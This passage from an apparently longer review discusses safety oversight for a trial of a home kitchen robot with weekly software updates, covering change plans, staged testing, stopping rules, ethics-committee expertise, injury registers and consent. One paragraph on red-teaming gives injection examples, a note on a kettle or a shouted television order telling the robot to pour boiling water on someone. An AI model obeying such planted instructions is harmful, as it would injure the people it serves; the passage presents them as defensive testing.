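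The kitchen team would have to go back to the committee for a change that the plan does not include, or for a planned change made in a way that the protocol does not allow. In the FDA's example of the second case, a company retrains its software for recommending ventilator settings as planned, but needs a new application because it checks the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. The kitchen team would likewise have to go back to the committee if its dummy broke and it tested an update on students instead.

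*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds triggers specific to robots, including new tools, loads, workspaces and users. It suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when a change affects the robot's body, its core behaviour or the hazards people face. In the kitchen trial, a new user might be a grandson who moves in during week two, so that the robot shares the kitchen with a child even though its software hasn't changed.

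The plan should also name who may change the safety limits. In the Cornell feeding trial, experimenters lowered a distance limit during a meal. In the kitchen trial, the engineers who train the model should not be able to raise the speed cap, since they are most likely to want a faster robot.

Both the FDA and robotics researchers recommend planning for rollback, which means reinstalling an earlier version when a new one causes trouble. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) explains that robots need it because a retrained skill comes without a list of what has changed, and a fault may appear only in use. But rollback restores only the software. Tsai and colleagues point out that the physical world has no reset, and that a tool the robot has dirtied stays dirty when it switches tasks. If an update erases the robot's record that a knife has cut raw chicken, reinstalling the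 old version will not restore that record.

Approving the rules in advance is probably the only way to have weekly updates and still review them. A committee that meets monthly could not review the updates one at a time, because the trial would be over before it had considered the second. The plan takes longer to write and approve than an ordinary protocol, and researchers may object to the delay.

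Some evidence suggests that the method is workable. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, under a plan the FDA had authorised. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original on patients whose data the developers had not used in training. However, Fibresolve does not control a robot, and one successful update does not show that such plans prevent harm. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices did not use such a plan between 2023 and 2025.

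A vague plan could also do more harm than having none, because the team could cite it to justify almost any update. European law leaves room for such plans. The AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that a developer defined beforehand, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A committee can protect itself by asking the team to name an update that the plan would forbid. If the team cannot, the plan is too loose.

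### From simulation to frail users

Researchers should try even a well-tested version with other people before trying it with those it could hurt most. The main precedent comes from surgery, where surgeons keep adjusting a new operation or device while they learn to use it. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* says surgeons needed their own pathway partly because drug trials assume that every patient gets the same drug.

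That pathway is IDEAL, first published in 2009 and named after its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. According to *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, the first stage involves fewer than ten highly selected patients, and the second involves a few selected patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, recounts advice that developers of surgical robots containing AI should examine the AI by itself, then test it in simulators, and only then use it in an operation on a person.

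*Physical AI* (2026), a different review from the survey with the same main title, similarly recommends that robots in general start high-risk tasks in simulation, on real control hardware connected to a simulation, or in a restricted space. The kitchen team could follow a sequence like this one, with numbers that are only illustrative.

| Step | People exposed | What the robot does | Condition for going on |
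|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None | Every permitted request, with simulated people walking in and out | No contact above the force limit |
| Test kitchen | Staff outside the robot's reach | The same requests, with real objects and a dummy | 300 runs without excess force |
| Staff | Two trained employees | Cold drinks and plastic dishes | The stop button works in every position |
| Healthy volunteers | Ten adults who can easily step back | The same, plus requests the volunteers make up | The team can explain every rescue |
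| First homes | Two older participants | Cold food and cups with lids | One week without a pause |
| Full trial | All 20 participants | The same | The stopping rule permits it |

Each group of participants is there for a different reason. Employees know where the stop button is and what a fault looks like, but they may find it hard to refuse, so the team should ask for volunteers and let employees decline privately. Healthy volunteers make requests that no engineer thought of, but they tell the team less about injury because they can step away from a badly aimed arm.

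The table also restricts what the robot may carry, for a reason that Liu and Liu (2026) explain well in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*. They argue that a robot's permission to perform an action should depend both on its skill and on whether people can recover from a failure. They ask whether somebody would detect the failure, whether anyone could interrupt it, whether its effects are reversible or treatable, and whether the damage has a limit.

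Dropping a plastic plate would easily pass these tests, but spilling a pan of boiling water would fail at least two of them, because nobody can stop water that is already falling and a bad scald may cause permanent damage. A robot would therefore have to serve tea lukewarm or in a closed cup, even if it had poured a thousand cups without a spill. Liu and Liu wrote about clinical care, using the example of moving a patient in bed, and they say their framework still needs testing in practice.

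Weekly updates complicate the sequence, because the robot updated each Monday has skipped most of the steps. In *From scanner to scalpel*, Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026) adapt IDEAL to medical AI and suggest sending each major update back to an appropriate earlier stage. An update that retrains cup grasping might then go straight from the dummy to the homes, while a new way of approaching a seated person would go back to tests with staff and healthy volunteers. The team could also start each version in two homes on Monday and in the other 18 on Tuesday. This could reveal a gross fault before it reaches every home, though two sessions would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a hundred.

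Saini and colleagues also recommend a silent trial, in which software runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. In the kitchen, the new version could receive the camera images and calculate commands while the old version moved the arm. Engineers could then look at every moment when the two versions' commands differed, but they could not see how the new version's movements would have ended, because the arm never made them.

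*Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* reports a Dutch trial of an operation for cancer of the gullet. The surgeons assessed every operation on a form that divided it into four phases, and noted changes to make in the next one. A robotics team could keep the same kind of log, with the reason for each update and the sessions that prompted it.

The later assessment stage needs a locked version of the controller, which rules out weekly updates. The kitchen trial is therefore a development study, and the team should not present its results as proof that the final robot is safe. Showing that would require a second trial with the controller locked.

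Medicine has long used staged testing, but IDEAL is recommended more often than it is completed. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that published evaluations of most surgical robots went no further than the exploration stage. Only the robots of Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci, had been evaluated at every stage, which took more than twenty years. The closest evidence from robotics is probably the Magdeburg pain experiments, which began with the arms and legs and reported no injuries, but had no comparison group that started with the head.

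Small laboratories that say they cannot afford a test kitchen, a sensor-equipped dummy and a new round of tests every week don't have to update their controllers that often. A team that freezes its controller for four weeks tests it once, needs no change plan and gets 400 sessions of evidence about a single version. It gives up some improvement during the trial, which seems reasonable.

### Six gates for healthcare robots

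A proposal published in December 2026 deals directly with foundation-model robots. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports on the *npj Health Systems* article that presents it. The framework has six gates and calls for safety checks throughout a robot's life. It emphasizes deliberate attacks more than the other proposals do, because a hacked or deceived robot can injure someone.

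The article treats encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs as mandatory baseline protections. With authentication, the kitchen robot's arm would accept an update only if it could verify that the team sent it. Without this check, somebody who broke into the home network could install a version that had not been tested on a dummy.

The article also recommends red-teaming, in which testers try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sounds. In a kitchen, for example, testers could stick a note on the kettle with an instruction to pour the water over the nearest person's hand, or play a television programme in which an actor shouts orders. Filters should judge what an input means instead of looking for banned words, and should cover every type of input the robot receives.

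The framework was written for hospitals and care, so a university kitchen trial would be using it in a related field. Its safeguards are sensible, and computer security has relied on several of them for decades, but the framework as a whole is an untested proposal. There is also little clinical experience to test it on. Nandi's clearest medical example is SRT-H, a robot that carried out two stages of gallbladder removal by itself, on eight gallbladders taken from pigs.

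### Independent monitoring and stopping rules

Large drug trials often have a monitoring committee, independent of the researchers, that reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Saini and colleagues propose a similar system for medical AI, with thresholds set in advance for raising an alert, stopping, rolling back and retesting. Applying either approach to a kitchen robot is an analogy, although the calculations are the same.

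Suppose the committee decides that the robot may exceed its force limit on a person in at most 1 session in 100. If the true rate is exactly that, and sessions are independent, the chance of no such session in the first 20 is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5%. This leaves

1 − 0.818 − 0.165 ≈ 0.017

for two or more. A robot that met the standard would therefore produce two such sessions in its first 20 less than 2% of the time. When it happens, the sensible conclusion is that the robot probably does not meet the standard, so the trial pauses.

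The team can add later checks in the same way. The table shows the chance that the trial has paused by each check, for a robot that just meets the standard and for one that exceeds its force limit five times as often.

| Sessions so far | Pause if the limit was exceeded in | Chance of a pause by then, true rate 1% | Chance of a pause by then, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 1.7% | 26% |
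| 50 | 3 or more | 2.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 4 or more | 3.6% | 77% |

False alarms are rare and cause a delay of a few days. Missed alarms are the bigger problem, since a robot at five times the permitted rate passes the first check about three times in four. A team's report that "the stopping rule was never triggered" is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

The permitted rate is also worth reconsidering. Each participant has 20 sessions, so at a rate of one session in 100, about 18% of participants would feel excess force at least once. For people with fragile bones, the committee might want a lower rate, or a lower force limit than the one derived from healthy adults of working age.

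The count of excesses should restart with each version, while a separate total runs for the whole trial. Otherwise, three weeks with few excesses could hide a fourth with many. Sessions are also not fully independent. Two excesses in the same home may have a shared cause, such as a table too close to the wall, so staff should stop using the robot there even if the total is below the threshold.

The trial should pause after a single broken bone, scald, blow to the head or failed stop button. After a feeding robot's stop button failed at the University of Washington, the next participant ate with the robot before the team had repaired the button. A written rule would have required a pause, rather than leaving the decision to researchers in the middle of a busy week.

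Pausing the trial is also different from cutting the power, since the robot may be holding a full pan. The pause procedure should include steps for staff to take the pan out of the gripper.

If all the homes are running by Tuesday, the first 20 sessions with a new version will be over that evening, so somebody has to read the force logs daily. In a small laboratory, an engineer and a doctor from other departments could do this instead of a full board, provided that they have no stake in the results and that only they can restart the trial.

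### An engineer on the ethics committee

A committee needs some technical knowledge to judge whether the plan, the stages and the stopping rule make sense. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide from a clinical-research centre at Harvard and a Boston hospital, advises committees to seek outside advice on unfamiliar questions and to ask for more information when a protocol doesn't describe the AI in enough detail. Its examples of what a risk analysis might cover are clinical decisions, bias and privacy. A committee that considered only these risks could review the kitchen robot's recordings carefully but overlook how hard its arm could hit someone.

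A machine-safety engineer with a vote would probably ask. Full membership would go beyond US rules but is close to what China already requires. There is no good evidence yet on whether it reduces injuries, but the workshop with compliance officers described earlier does suggest that reviewers misjudge technology they don't know.

Some researchers will object that committees already exceed their competence, and that an engineer on the committee would tempt it to redesign the robot. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) write that traditional review boards struggle to keep pace with AI, which causes delays and gaps in risk assessment. They propose matching the depth of review to a project's maturity and its possible effect on people. For the kitchen trial, the committee could leave the model's design to the team and concentrate on what happens to the participant when the model is wrong, which it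 can assess without understanding the network's parameters.

The engineer could also reduce the risk of false assurance from paperwork, because the committee would learn more from an afternoon of testing than from another twenty pages of protocol. A form would have recorded that the feeding robot in Washington had an emergency stop, but an engineer who visited the test kitchen could press the button while the arm was moving, unplug the network cable, and put a hand-sized sensor between the gripper and the table.

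### Injury registers and compensation

If nobody is hurt in the kitchen trial, the true injury rate could still be as high as 14% of participants. If nobody were hurt in ten similar trials with 200 people in all, that upper limit would fall to about 1.5%, but only if the teams pooled their results. Surgeons have pooled results for new robots. *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* used a registry to evaluate operations with the Versius, a British surgical robot.

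A register for robot trials would need to record the number of people and sessions, the controller version, every injury, and every rescue by staff. Without the number of sessions, a careful team that reported three near misses in 400 sessions would look worse than a careless team that reported none in 20.

Teams may fear that competitors or lawyers will use their reports. A robotics register could reduce this fear by collecting reports in confidence and publishing them without names, as NASA has done since the 1970s with reports of near misses from American pilots and other aviation staff. Some teams would still be easy to recognise, because the field has so few trials. Entering the data should take a small laboratory little extra work, because the stopping rule already requires most of it.

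The Common Rule does not require compensation for injuries, so the committee would have to ask for insurance like the Magdeburg volunteers had. Those volunteers were healthy and strapped in place, so insuring 20 people over 75 will probably cost more per person.

The insurance also needs clear terms. Roughly a quarter of people over 65 fall each year, so there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 20 participants would fall during the four weeks even without a robot in the house. If the policy pays only when the robot caused the injury, a participant with a broken hip may have to prove that the arm startled her. She would not have to prove this if the policy covered any injury during a session, whoever was at fault. A university could buy one policy for all its robot studies, which would help the smaller laboratories most.

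### Consent to a robot that will change

When appropriate, the Common Rule requires researchers to warn participants of unforeseeable risks and tell them about significant new findings. The robot in the kitchen trial is certain to change, so the consent form should state this. The FDA similarly recommends that manufacturers of devices with a change plan state in the labelling that updates may alter how the device performs.

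For the kitchen robot, the form could explain that the software changes every week, that a new version may reach or pause differently, and that the team will test each version on a dummy first. It should also give the limits that will not change, such as the top speed. Before the first session with each version, staff could let the participant watch the robot work from across the room, so that its new movements do not startle her.

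Participants could also have the right to keep the previous version when the robot is updated. The team would collect less data on the new version, but participants would have an alternative to accepting every update or leaving the study. This may not always be possible, for example if the old version has a fault.

Participants need to give separate consent for the recordings, because the robot learns from them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists consent, retention and access to recorded scenes among the issues a team has to settle when robots learn in homes. A participant who withdraws in week two can have her videos deleted, but the model trained on them is already running on robots in 19 other kitchens. Researchers should state this in the consent form.

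The argument for better consent forms is that people should know what they are agreeing to. There is little direct evidence that better forms prevent injuries, and an 80-year-old who has read about weekly updates can still be scalded. Her consent also does not cover anyone else in the house. Staff can ask a husband or regular carer to agree separately, but a visiting grandchild cannot give valid consent, so staff should park the robot and switch it off until the child has left the kitchen.
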